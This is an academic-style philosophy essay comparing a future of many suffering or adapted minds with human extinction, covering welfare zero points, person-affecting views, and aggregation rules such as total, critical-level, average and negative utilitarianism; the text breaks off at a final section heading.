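# Is a Future of Suffering Worse Than Human Extinction, and Does It Matter if the Minds in It Are Adapted?

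## The question and the ideas it needs

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. One of its problems is how to rank a future full of minds in terrible conditions against one in which humanity has died out, or nobody exists at all. The problem gets harder if those minds have adapted to their conditions, because it is unclear whether the conditions are terrible for them or only look terrible to us.

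The question compares a future in which nobody exists with one in which, for example, a trillion minds work nearly all the time for just enough to keep themselves running. They are often distressed, but if asked whether they would rather not exist, they say they want to live.

Much of the first picture comes from a serious forecast. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of "ems", computer emulations of human minds that are cheap to copy. He expects ems to work most of the time because their wages will be near subsistence. But he thinks they would have lives worth living, so the distress in the first picture is an addition to his forecast.

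People who compare the two futures disagree, often about different things. Some think the distress is reason enough not to want such lives to begin. Others accept what the minds themselves say about their lives. Someone else may grant that each life is slightly better than nothing for the one who lives it, but still see no reason to want a trillion of them. For some people, welfare is only part of what matters. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) discusses Johann Frick's view that humanity has "final" value, a worth of its own like that of great art or natural wonders, and that this gives us a reason to prevent its extinction.

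Philosophers are similarly divided over ordinary human survival, even without the prospect of a hellish future. Mogensen (2023) collects some of their positions in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Derek Parfit leaned towards thinking the future worth having, though he wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good. David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life. Todd May takes seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable because of the torment people inflict on animals. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen concluded that we should stay committed to humanity's survival while taking the arguments against it seriously. Optimists share some of the worry too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*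 by granting that future humans might have terrible lives that they cannot escape.

### What "extinction" covers

In the first of the two futures, which we call a hell future, most minds live in conditions that we would judge terrible. The term leaves open whether their lives are bad for them, since that is in dispute.

The other side of the comparison needs more care, because people use "extinction" for at least three outcomes:

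- Humans die out and animals remain. An engineered pandemic would probably end this way, as Mogensen points out, because pathogens do not cross easily between distantly related species. On Toby Ord's estimate, which Mogensen cites, such pandemics make up about a fifth of this century's total existential risk.
- Humans die out and other minds take their place. These could be artificial minds, emulations, or some other animal lineage that evolves high intelligence.
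- No being with welfare exists from some date on. This is an empty future.

In the middle case, which causes the most confusion, Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but billions upon billions of emulated minds, which descend from scans of human brains and have a psychology much like ours. Many people would not call that human extinction. He thinks the right definition depends on why we care about extinction. Someone who wants to conserve what already exists will ask how similar the successors are to us in body and mind, while someone who wants good values to govern the future will care more about how the successors came by their values. The second person can accept very alien descendants if they became alien for the right reasons.

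An online debate in March 2025 ran into this problem. The *Discussion Thread* asked whether it is better to work on reducing the chance of "our" extinction or on improving the futures in which we survive, and a footnote defined "our" as covering all Earth-originating intelligent life. So if an AI killed every human and carried on by itself, that counted as survival. One participant thought the footnote completely changed the ordinary meaning of the question, and ignored it when voting. The organisers then suggested counting worlds with morally valuable digital minds as survival, and worlds under an AI with no moral value as extinction. Another participant objected that this builds a moral verdict into the definition, so people who disagree about what is valuable would still disagree about what counts as extinction.

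A hell future can therefore also be a future of human extinction, if the trillion minds in it are not human. The simplest comparison is between a hell future and an empty one. If humans die out but animals survive, the animals' lives may be good or bad, so anyone who ranks that future has to form some view about what those lives are like.

### Dying out and being gone

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of Going Extinct from the state of Being Extinct, roughly as dying differs from being dead. The process may involve billions of violent deaths, or no premature deaths if everyone decides not to have children. Nearly everyone agrees that the violent version would be horrific, including most people who think the resulting state would be an improvement.

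The disagreement is over the state of being extinct. Holders of what Torres calls equivalence views (Torres is one of them) think that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. Further-loss theorists think that the state adds something bad of its own. Parfit famously argued that the difference between 99% and 100% of humanity dying is far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because if everyone dies, the whole future is lost too. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than carrying on. Most of them still agree that suffering and early deaths on the way there would be bad, and many explicitly rule out any method that causes them. The philosopher Toby Handfield takes a somewhat different position in *A Good Exit*. He locates most of the badness of extinction in the lives of the final generations and denies that this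 badness is an impersonal evil that makes the world worse.

Ranking a hell future against an empty one means comparing two states, so it is easiest to imagine that everyone painlessly ceases to exist at the chosen date. If extinction would come some other way, the fear and the deaths can be counted separately. The comparison matters particularly for further-loss theorists. On the most obvious version of their view, Being Extinct is bad because the lives that would otherwise have existed would have had value. If those lives would have been spent in a hell future, it is no longer obvious that anything of value would be lost.

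Judging one outcome better than another also does not by itself justify bringing it about. Knutsson, a philosopher who has written on whether an empty world would be better than a populated one, says that of course nobody should advocate or engage in violence. Mogensen makes the more general point that which outcome is better is a separate question from what we ought to do. The answer to the first question bears on the second, but rights, promises and prohibitions on killing may bear on it too.

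### One past, two futures

Mogensen compares two possible worlds that share the actual past and differ only after some date, so nothing that happened before then makes either world better or worse than the other. The comparison therefore excludes an older question, whether the world's existence has been worthwhile. Schopenhauer thought it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon. Knutsson sets out a related thesis that, considering history so far and leaving the future aside, it would have been better if the world had never existed. Someone could accept that thesis and still think the future will be good enough to be worth having, or reject it and expect the future to be a disaster.

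The date can be quite near, since humanity could survive until 2100 and then for a very long time afterwards. Mogensen's question differs from the ranking of a hell future because he asks about survival as a whole, which is a gamble over good and bad outcomes. A hell future is only one of those outcomes, so even if it is worse than an empty future, that alone does not make survival a bad bet.

Every being with moral status counts on both sides of the comparison. A being has moral status if it or its interests matter morally in their own right. Many philosophers think moral status requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some think consciousness is enough even without pleasant or unpleasant feelings, and others think having preferences could be enough without consciousness. Mogensen now argues, in the interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, that consciousness may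 be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. The choice between these views hardly matters for a biological hell future, since people and other mammals have moral status on all of them. If the trillion minds are software, the choice could determine whether anyone in the hell future has welfare we need to count.

### Welfare, and the theories of it

A theory of which outcomes are better than which is an axiology. Most axiologies give a large role to welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it, and there are three main families of theory about what welfare consists in:

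- Hedonism: a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure, and badly to the extent that it contains suffering.
- Desire satisfaction: a life goes well to the extent that the one who lives it gets what they want.
- Objective list theories: some things, such as friendship, knowledge or freedom, make a life go better whether or not the person enjoys them or wants them.

Which of these theories is right may not matter much for the worst cases. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that minds in enormous suffering probably aren't flourishing, have unsatisfied preferences, and lack most of what an objective list contains. That seems right for someone being tortured, but it is much less clear for the overworked trillion. A hedonist has to weigh the workers' distress against whatever pleasure they get. A desire theorist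 will point out that one of the workers' strongest desires, to go on living, is satisfied every day. An objective list theorist will ask whether they have friends and whether they could leave their jobs.

### Fates worse than extinction

Sotala and Gloor start from the common belief that some fates are worse than death, and suggest that some may also be worse than extinction, since a civilisation could survive with most people suffering enormously for most of their lives. Their evidence for fates worse than death includes a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, a majority of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube, and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor admit that the patients had not necessarily experienced the conditions they were judging. They also put some weight on voluntary euthanasia, where people in bad conditions do choose to die.

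The analogy is decent but not exact. A patient who judges a condition worse than death is deciding whether a life is worth continuing. Most of the minds in a hell future do not exist yet, so for them the question is whether a life is worth starting, and a person could reasonably answer the two questions differently.

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The definition does not take into account how much happiness exists alongside the suffering. Suppose a future contains 10^35 happy beings and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The risk of that event is an s-risk because the event would cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. But this future would still have ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, and most people who think happiness can ever make up for suffering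 would prefer it to an empty future. The definition therefore does not require the outcome to be worse than extinction.

Sotala and Gloor define when the line is crossed using a deliberately simple count, in which a predominantly happy life scores +1, never existing scores 0, and a predominantly unhappy life scores −1. They then distinguish three kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | What has to happen | Worse than an empty future, on the simple count? |
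|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, a fraction of the population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history put together | Not necessarily |
| Net suffering | At some time, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones | Yes at that time, but later happy lives may reverse it |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live | Yes |

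The count is deliberately crude. A mildly unhappy life gets the same −1 as a life of torture. More importantly, someone first has to decide whether each of the trillion minds is a +1 or a −1, and adaptation matters to that decision.

### The adaptation argument

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) made an early version of the argument about uploads, his earlier word for ems. He expected evolution to give most of them values on which life is worth having even when it is hard or short. The general argument is that selection, habit or deliberate design will fit minds to their environment, however harsh, so what would be torment for us may be ordinary or even welcome to them. On this view, when we call their lives bad we are projecting our own reactions onto minds that do not share them, and a future full of such minds may be better than an empty one.

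### What a ranking has to supply

Anyone who wants to rank the trillion minds against nobody, and to have reasons for the ranking, needs three things.

One idea the question needs is a zero point, the welfare level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Without it, we can't tell whether the hell future contains a trillion slightly good lives or a trillion slightly bad ones. Knowing that these lives are much worse than ours isn't enough to tell, because a life can be that much worse and still be good.

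The question also needs a rule for adding up lives, because people who agree about how well each life goes may still rank the futures in opposite ways. Suppose 900 billion of the minds are a little above the zero point and 100 billion are far below it. A total utilitarian, who sums all welfare, needs to know how far below zero those lives are before ranking this future against an empty one. A negative utilitarian, who counts only the bad, can already judge the empty future better.

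The last idea is a standpoint from which to judge, since the minds in the hell future and the people contemplating it now may judge the same lives differently. Hanson asks people to study their likely descendants closely before disowning them. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes his answer to anyone who still wants to disown them after that: "I cannot confidently say you are wrong." His request seems fair, but even a complete description of how ems live would not settle whose reaction to it should count.

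## What it means for a life to be worse than nothing

If one of the trillion workers has a life below the zero point, that life is bad for her. People often express this by saying that she would be better off if she had never existed, but philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense. *Better to Be Than Not to Be?* quotes an old Jewish saying, which laments that we would all be better off unborn, given how awful life is, and then adds that hardly anyone has such luck. The joke is that someone who was never born does not exist to be lucky.

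### The missing person

When we say an operation made someone better off, we compare how she is doing with how she would have been doing without it. If she had never existed, she would not have been doing well or badly, so there would be nothing to compare. Jan Narveson, an early writer on population ethics, asked whom we are comparing a happy child with. The child was not less happy before birth, and there is no unborn version of the child who missed out.

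John Broome, a philosopher who has written at length on the value of lives, turned this into an argument, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, examine. For someone called Ann, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose it is better for Ann that she lives than that she never lived at all.
2. Then if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her.
3. But if she had never lived, there would have been no Ann for it to be worse for.
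4. So it cannot be better for Ann that she lives.

The same argument works with "worse" in place of "better". If it is sound, even a life of torture is not worse for Ann than never existing.

That becomes a serious problem for anyone who also accepts what Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call the Person Affecting Restriction, the idea that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. If we accept both ideas, a hell future can't be worse than an empty one, whatever happens to the people in it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use a slightly different example, in which future people will have either excellent lives or hellish ones. The two groups are equally large but contain different people, and those of us alive now do equally well either way. Together, the two ideas imply that the excellent future is no better than the hellish one. Almost nobody will accept that, so we have to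 reject at least one of the ideas.

### Can existence be better or worse for someone?

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think it can, and they reject step 2. On their account, "better for" relates two states of affairs to a person. States of affairs are abstract, so they exist whether or not they obtain, but a person exists only if she is alive. In a world where Ann lives, she and both states of affairs exist, so living can be better for her than never having lived. In a world without Ann, there is no person to complete the relation, so never having lived would not have been worse for her. Step 2 infers what would be true in a world without Ann from what is true in a world with her. This kind of inference is usually safe, but only because we usually compare outcomes in which the person exists either way.

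This leaves the question of what makes living better for Ann if she has no welfare at all in the other world. Melinda Roberts answers that a person who does not exist has a welfare level of zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find this nonsensical, because having any level of welfare requires existing. They suggest imagining a guardian angel who cares only about Ann. The angel would prefer her to exist if her welfare would be positive, and not to exist if it would be negative. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admit that the account may be circular if acting "for her sake" just means caring about what is better for her. The angel also can't help us find the zero point when we rank a hell future, because it has to know whether Ann's welfare is positive or negative before it can form a preference.

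Krister Bykvist, like Broome, rejects the comparison between a life and non-existence, but he thinks a wretched life can still harm the person who lives it. *The Benefits of Coming into Existence* (Bykvist 2007) distinguishes absolute benefits and harms from comparative ones. Someone has an absolute benefit if her state is good for her, and a comparative benefit if it is better for her than some alternative. A dying cancer patient whose treatment dulls the pain gets only a comparative benefit, because her state is still bad. Bykvist thinks a life can be an absolute benefit or harm but never a comparative one, because non-existence has no value for anyone, not even neutral value.

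Nils Holtug argued that nonexistence has neutral value for a person because nothing good or bad happens to someone who does not exist. Broome replied that this does not follow, just as the fact that logic has no temperature does not mean that it is at zero degrees and colder than the ocean. Bykvist adds that if the absence of good and bad were enough for neutral value, the number 6 would also have neutral value for him.

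Derek Parfit had already defended a position of this kind in 1984. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report, he held that bringing someone into existence can be good for that person without being *better* for them than the alternative. "Good for Ann" describes the life Ann has and implies nothing about a world without her, so Broome's argument doesn't apply.

### Why "bad for her" is enough for a ranking

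If a life can be bad for the one who lives it, we can say that an outcome is worse because it contains such lives, even if we refuse to compare them with non-existence. We would have to give up the idea that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, but Parfit thought there were good reasons to give that up anyway.

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagines a woman, Clare, who can conceive a child now or wait two months and conceive a different child. The first child would have a disease that does no harm until it kills at forty. The second would live to eighty. If Clare doesn't wait, her choice isn't worse for her child, who has a life well worth living and would otherwise never have existed. Most people still think her choice makes the outcome worse. Parfit makes the same point about a cheap energy policy that causes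 deadly floods and heat waves centuries later. The policy is worse for none of its victims, because different people would have been born under a different policy.

Clare's case compares one child with another, but here we are comparing a hell future of a trillion minds with an empty one. Parfit says that cases with different numbers of people raise the hardest questions. Clare's case doesn't answer those questions, but it removes the objection that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for nobody. To rank the two futures, we also need the premise that lives that are bad for those living them count against an outcome, which few people deny. If every life in the hell future is bad, that premise implies that the empty future is better. If some of the lives are good, we also need a rule for weighing them against the bad ones.

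Anyone who wants to keep the Person Affecting Restriction can take Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view and say that the hell future is worse for its residents than never existing. The ranking is the same, so I think the dispute about non-existence matters less here than it first seems. It is harder to work out which lives are bad.

### A zero point without non-existence

A definition of the zero point doesn't need to mention non-existence. Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, builds one from a suggestion in Broome's book *Weighing Lives*, using only comparisons between longer and shorter lives:

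- A person's life is neutral at a time if stopping then would be exactly as good for her as going on in the same way.
- A life is constantly neutral if it is neutral at every time.
- A life is good for someone if it is better for her than a constantly neutral life, and bad for her if it is worse.

The zero point is then the level of a constantly neutral life. This assumes that going on living can be better or worse for someone. Epicurus argued that death generally does not harm the person who dies. *A Life Worth Living* (2004), a chapter of Broome's book, rejects a view associated with Epicurus, that extending a life is normally neutral. If that view were right, every level of welfare would count as neutral and the method would give no zero point.

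### Broome's neutral level

The zero point concerns how good a life is for the person living it. Broome calls the level at which adding a life makes the *world* neither better nor worse the neutral level for existence. The two levels may differ.

Many people would say there is no single level. They think adding a miserable life is bad, but that across a wide range of ordinary lives, adding a person is neither good nor bad in itself. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) says he shares this intuition but argues that it can't be right. Suppose adding Ann at a welfare level of either 3 or 8 is exactly as good as not adding her. Then a world with Ann at 3 is exactly as good as one with her at 8, even though the second world is better for Ann and worse for nobody.

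One could reply that "neutral" means neither better nor worse, without meaning equally good. Broome objects with an example in which a man will live to eighty, and we add a woman whose life is near the bottom of the neutral range. By assumption, this does not make the world worse. Then we make her life much better, though still within the neutral range, but the man dies at sixty. If her gain is large enough, this second change is an improvement, so the final world should be no worse than the first. Yet the only differences from the first world are that the man has lost twenty years and someone with a neutral life exists. A harm plus something neutral ought to be bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out harms. It could cancel out the badness of all the deaths from global warming, merely because warming also changes the size of the population. He concludes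 that there is at most one neutral level.

This level need not be the zero point, and in *Weighing Lives* Broome sets it higher. In a passage that Bykvist quotes, he says that a life at the zero point is "perhaps as bad as life in a coma", and that it would very plausibly be better if a whole life like that never started. Views that set the level above zero are called critical-level views. Suppose the level is 5 and every worker in the hell future has a life at 2. Each life is good for the worker who lives it but makes the world worse, and a trillion such lives make it much worse than an empty world.

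Bykvist doesn't think the coma supports this. By definition, a life at the zero point isn't bad for the person, so its badness would have to be impersonal. Broome suggests elsewhere that such a life is bad because it is meaningless, but his theory counts only welfare and how it is distributed, so it can't distinguish a coma from a life absorbed in a worthwhile struggle whose pains and pleasures cancel at every moment. Bykvist advises putting the neutral level at the zero point. His objection to Broome's reason seems right, but someone who thinks meaning matters apart from welfare could still set the neutral level higher.

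### Four tests

We can't tell from these definitions which side of zero a particular life is on. To decide, people tend to use one of four tests, often without noticing that they could have used another.

A hypothetical worker is awake for sixteen hours a day. She works for twelve of them in moderate pain, feels little either way for two, and spends the last two with friends she loves. She is terrified of death. In this example, each hour of pain counts as −2 and each hour with her friends as +5.

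| Test | The worker's case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is there more pleasure than pain? | −24 from work and +10 from the evening, so −14 a day | Bad life |
| Would she skip the experience by being unconscious? | She would skip the twelve hours of work and keep the evening | Mostly bad hours |
| Does she want to go on living? | Yes, desperately | Good life |
| Would she choose to live the same life again? | No | Bad life |

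The total in the first row is less precise than it looks, because it depends on numbers I made up. If an hour with her friends counts as +13, the day comes to +2 and her life is good. Nobody has a well-established way to weigh back pain against friendship. This test also assumes that only pleasure and pain matter, which an objective list theorist will deny.

Some people use the skip test to argue that most poor people and wild animals have lives that are not worth living, because those making the argument would rather be unconscious for an hour than live an hour of such a life. A commenter in an online discussion of Hanson's views gave a good reply. He would happily skip a dull flight, but if he were going to die right after it, he would much rather have those few uncomfortable hours than die at once. He also expected that some ecstatically happy future person would rather be unconscious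 for an hour than live an hour of the commenter's life, which the commenter still thinks is worth living.

In both versions the alternative to the flight is no experience at all, yet his preference reverses. One explanation is that the two flights wouldn't feel the same. Part of what makes a flight dull is waiting for something better, and someone with only three hours left may find plenty to think about. Another is that he fears death and would accept hours that are bad in themselves to delay it. If the first explanation is correct, the skip test was misleading about the hours, but if the second is correct, the test was right and his wish to live was misleading. So I don't think the plane journey refutes the skip test, but it does show that wanting to skip an hour is weak evidence that the hour is below zero, and even weaker evidence about a whole life.

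The worker's desperate wish to go on living has a similar problem. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. You then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which is always available. Neither the desire nor the dose feels good or bad. If a life goes better the more desires it satisfies, weighted by their strength, then the addiction has greatly improved yours. Parfit finds this implausible. He prefers to count only "global" preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. Your global preference would be not to become an addict.

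The worker's terror of death may be like the addict's craving, a strong desire that she satisfies daily without getting anything good from it. Or she may have thought about the years ahead, evenings included, and want them. To find out which, we could imagine removing the terror and asking her again. If she still wants to go on, something in her life is probably worth having to her, but if she doesn't care either way, her earlier answer came mostly from fear.

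Asking whether she would live the same life again takes in her whole life, which seems closer to what we want to know. But people could decline to repeat a good life because once was enough. How we put the offer also matters. If refusing means dying tonight, she may again answer out of terror and accept. Bykvist also points out that what is good for a person is not the same as what she desires or judges valuable, which is a reason for caution about both tests.

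### Starting and continuing

The worker wants to go on living but would not choose her life again, and she is not necessarily confused. David Benatar points out that "a life worth living" can mean a life worth starting, meaning that it is good enough to create, or a life worth continuing, meaning that someone who already has it has reason to go on.

Benatar sets different standards for whether a life is worth starting and whether it is worth continuing. Someone who already exists usually has plans, attachments and an interest in staying alive, so things have to be very bad before death is better for her. Nobody has such an interest before existing. We might therefore think a condition is bad enough to count against creating a child who would have it, but still find it absurd to tell people with that condition that they would be better off dead.

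The two judgements can also differ for a simpler reason. Suppose someone's first twenty years come to −60 and her next forty will come to +20. At twenty she has good reason to go on, even though her life as a whole will come to −40.

Benatar goes much further. Mogensen describes his position as an extreme version of the view that human lives are not worth starting because of the suffering in them. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* sets out one of his arguments, which rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. If a person exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. On this view, never existing has an advantage over any life that contains some pain.

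Bykvist argues that nothing can benefit somewho could not possibly enjoy it, so the absence of pain can't be good *for* a person who never exists. Benatar must therefore mean that it is good in some other way. On his view, a wonderful life with one toothache would still be far above the zero point for the person living it, yet not worth starting. We can reject his asymmetry, as many philosophers do, and still distinguish between starting a life and continuing one.

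That distinction matters for the trillion workers who say they want to live. Their saying so is evidence that their lives are worth continuing, and a strong reason not to kill them. But the ranking depends on whether their lives are worth starting, and their wish to go on is only indirect evidence about that. It would be more relevant if they said they were glad their lives had begun, though Benatar distrusts people's judgements on that point as well. Once the workers exist, the question becomes whether their lives should continue, so someone could consistently hope today that the hell future never begins, and a century from now oppose switching the workers off.

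### How much of the zero point is a choice

We can be fairly confident about some of this. We can rank the two futures without assigning a welfare level to people who don't exist. A life with a great deal of suffering and nothing good is below zero on any of the definitions, even if whoever is living it is too afraid of death to want it to end. And even when a life is above zero for the person living it, whether adding it improves the world can remain an open question.

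We have to stipulate other parts. We can define the zero point by a constantly neutral life, by what a guardian angel would prefer, or by the good and bad things in a life cancelling out, and we aren't forced to choose any one of these. We also have to stipulate the rate at which pleasure makes up for pain, at least until someone finds a way to measure it. Bykvist thinks the level at which a life is neutral for a person is itself vague. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, lists the zero point of value among the considerations that could raise or lower an estimate of humanity's future.

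How much the choice of zero point matters depends on how bad the lives are. If the workers are in agony, their lives fall below any reasonable zero point. If their lives are close to the zero point, a small change in where we set it could move the value of each life from +0.1 to −0.1, and the total for a trillion workers from +100 billion to −100 billion.

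## Adding up good and bad lives

Three small invented futures show how much a ranking can depend on the rule for adding up lives:

- A contains 1,000 lives at −10.
- B contains 1,000 lives at +20 and 100 lives at −50.
- C contains a million lives at +0.1.

The numbers are lifetime welfare levels, measured from the zero point, and the empty future has a value of 0. A is a hell future in which every life is bad for the person living it. In B, most people do well, but a minority have terrible lives. In C, nobody has a bad life or a very good one.

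### Six rules and one table

In the formulas below, V is the value of a future, N is the number of lives in it, w is the welfare level of one life, and Σ means "add up over all the lives".

- Total utilitarianism: V = Σ w.
- Critical-level utilitarianism: V = Σ (w − c), where c is the neutral level for existence, which Broome sets above zero. If c is zero, this is the same as total utilitarianism.
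- Average utilitarianism: V = (Σ w) / N.
- Negative utilitarianism: V = −Σ s, where s is the suffering in one life. Happiness counts for nothing, even if it comes in the same life as the suffering.
- Threshold views: some lives are so bad that no number of good lives can make up for adding one. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, defines this exactly. There is a welfare level t such that, for any existing population X and any group Y of good lives, X is better than X + Y + one life at t.
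- The procreation asymmetry: adding a life below zero makes an outcome worse, but adding a life above zero makes it neither better nor worse.

A threshold view applies to only some comparisons, so the table uses the total for the rest. The critical level is 1 and the threshold is −40. The last column shows the results if adaptation puts the lives in A at +1 instead of −10.

| Rule | A | B | C | A, adapted |
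|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −10,000 | +15,000 | +100,000 | +1,000 |
| Critical level | −11,000 | +13,900 | −900,000 | 0 |
| Average | −10 | +13.6 | +0.1 | +1 |
| Negative | −10,000 or lower | −5,000 or lower | 0 or lower | 0 or lower |
| Threshold | −10,000 | Worse than empty | +100,000 | +1,000 |
| Asymmetry | Worse than empty | Disputed | Neither better nor worse | Neither better nor worse |

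Every rule ranks A below the empty future. So if every life in a hell future is bad, we can usually rank it without first settling population ethics. The rules give different rankings for B, which is mixed, and C, which is barely good.

In most of these formulas, adaptation changes only the welfare level w. Each life in A gains 11, so the total and the critical-level value both rise by 11,000. The total is then positive, but the critical-level value is only zero. With a critical level of 2, it would still be −1,000, even though every adapted life is worth living.

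A negative utilitarian can't evaluate a life from w alone, because only its suffering counts. If a worker goes from −10 to +1 because her suffering disappears, she no longer counts against the future. If she still has 10 units of suffering but now has 11 units of joy as well, her welfare level is also +1, but she still counts as −10. This is also why the negative row includes "or lower". If each life in C contains 5 units of suffering and 5.1 of happiness, a negative utilitarian puts C at −5 million.

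Weaker views count happiness but give more weight to suffering. B has 20,000 units of welfare above zero and 5,000 below, so it becomes worse than an empty future once a unit below zero counts more than four times as much as a unit above. Prioritarians get a similar effect by adding up f(w) instead of w, where f rises more and more slowly. As Mogensen points out, a life at −50 then worsens an outcome more than a life at +50 improves it.

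### Barely good lives

On the total view, C is the best of the three futures, although nobody in it has a life much better than nothing. This is a small-scale example of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, states it this way: for any population of people with very high welfare, there is a better one in which everyone has very low positive welfare, other things being equal. For example, ten billion lives at +100 have a total welfare of one trillion, and more than ten trillion lives at +0.1 have a higher total.

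Some philosophers accept the conclusion. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* defends it with a series of small steps, an argument it presents as implicit in Parfit's own book. One version starts with 1,000 people at welfare level 20. First we raise them to 21 and add 1,000 people at 1. Nobody loses anything, and the newcomers have lives worth living. Michael Huemer calls this a "benign" addition. Then we bring everyone to 12, so the better-off half lose 9 and the much worse-off half gain 11. Both steps look like improvements. Repeating such steps, with lower and lower levels for the newcomers, leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

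To resist this, we have to deny that one of the steps was an improvement. Critical-level utilitarians object to adding people whose lives are below the critical level. But their view also implies, and this may be harder to accept, that a million people with lives slightly worth living are a much worse outcome than a thousand people whose lives are bad for them. In the table, C totals −900,000 and A totals −11,000.

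A positive critical level also makes the length of lives matter. If the level is 1, one long life with a welfare of 10 adds 9 to the world's value, while two half-length lives with a welfare of 5 each add only 8. Mogensen applies this to Hanson's ems. Hanson expects copies called spurs, which last for minutes or hours, to do most of the work in an em economy. Spurs may enjoy all of their short existence and still have a lifetime welfare below the critical level. If so, Hanson's future would be a moral catastrophe on this view even if no spur ever suffered.

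The Repugnant Conclusion is relevant to the adaptation argument because complete adaptation may well produce a future of many lives with welfare a little above zero. People who reject the Repugnant Conclusion already doubt that such a future is worth much.

### Average welfare and the dead

The average view gives no value for an empty future, because average welfare would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The table's 0 for an empty future is a stipulation and doesn't follow from the formula.

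We could avoid the problem by averaging over everyone who ever lives, including people who are already dead. Then the past matters, even though both futures share it. Suppose n people have lived so far, with average welfare a, and a future would add m people with average welfare b. The average changes by

m(b − a) / (n + m)

so the future improves the world whenever b is higher than a, even if both are negative. If 10,000 people have lived at −20, adding the 1,000 lives in A raises the average from −20 to about −19.1. On this view A is better than an empty future. But if those 10,000 people lived at +5, even the adapted version of A is worse than an empty future, because it lowers the average to about 4.6.

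Parfit thought this sort of thing was absurd. In a case he called Hell Three, which Mogensen recounts, most people have lives much worse than nothing because sadistic tyrants make them suffer. The tyrants truthfully promise that if these people have children, the children will suffer slightly less. On the average view, it would be better to have the children, since they would raise the average. Parfit also remarked that research on ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether we should have children, but on the average view it could be.

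People who aren't philosophers are less consistent about this. When Mogensen and colleagues showed them concrete examples of populations, participants tended to favour adding people with negative welfare if that raised the average, even when the added lives were close to the worst suffering imaginable. When asked about the same idea in the abstract, they leaned against it, giving it a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). It is hard to know which answer to trust, and the concrete examples may have led people to judge which group was better off instead of whether the extra lives should exist.

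The past may really have been miserable. Most of the animals that have lived on Earth were wild, and Mogensen thinks there are some reasons to fear that their lives were bad on average. Variable value theories have the same problem. They multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises and then levels off, so they behave like the total view when few beings have ever lived and like the average view when very many have.

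Views other than the average view can also imply that A isn't worse than an empty future. People who accept the Person Affecting Restriction, and also deny that existing can be worse for someone than never existing, can't say that A is worse. Parfit (2017) calls such principles "deeply mistaken", though he grants that they aren't obviously mistaken. Someone who values human achievement apart from welfare could also think that a miserable future contains enough achievement to be worth having.

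### Mixed futures and the asymmetry

The procreation asymmetry appeals to many people because it fits how they think about having children. If a child would be miserable, that is a strong reason not to have it, but the prospect of a happy child doesn't seem to be a reason to have one.

The asymmetry seems to make B worse than an empty future. The 100 bad lives count against B and the 1,000 good ones count for nothing, so B's total is −5,000. Nils Holtug used this reasoning to argue that the asymmetry favours human extinction, since at least a few of the billions of people who might come after us would be miserable.

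Mogensen replies that Holtug has assumed that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. People who accept the asymmetry have good reason to deny this, because they already have to accept that adding neutral lives can cancel out harms, which Broome called greedy neutrality. Mogensen also gives a more direct argument, which starts from a world with one person at 5:

1. Add two people at 1 each. Their lives are worth living, so on the asymmetry the world has not become worse.
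2. Now lower one of the newcomers from 1 to −1 and raise the other from 1 to 5. One loses 2 and the other gains 4, which is plausibly an improvement.
3. The final world is therefore not worse than the first, although it has an extra person whose life is bad.

We can try the same thing with B. Suppose its 1,100 people all start at +1, which on the asymmetry is no worse than an empty future. Then 1,000 of them rise by 19 to +20, and the other 100 fall by 51 to −50. Anyone who thinks this change is an improvement has to agree that B isn't worse than an empty future. But someone could deny that it's an improvement because 100 people would go from tolerable lives to terrible ones.

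So the asymmetry does not commit anyone to preferring extinction, but it gives little support to survival either. Neutral lives can cancel out goods as well as harms, so even if every future life were happy, the neutrality of those lives might cancel out any further value in humanity's survival. A defender of the asymmetry may have to say that many mixed futures are neither better nor worse than an empty one.

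### Is there a limit to how bad suffering can be?

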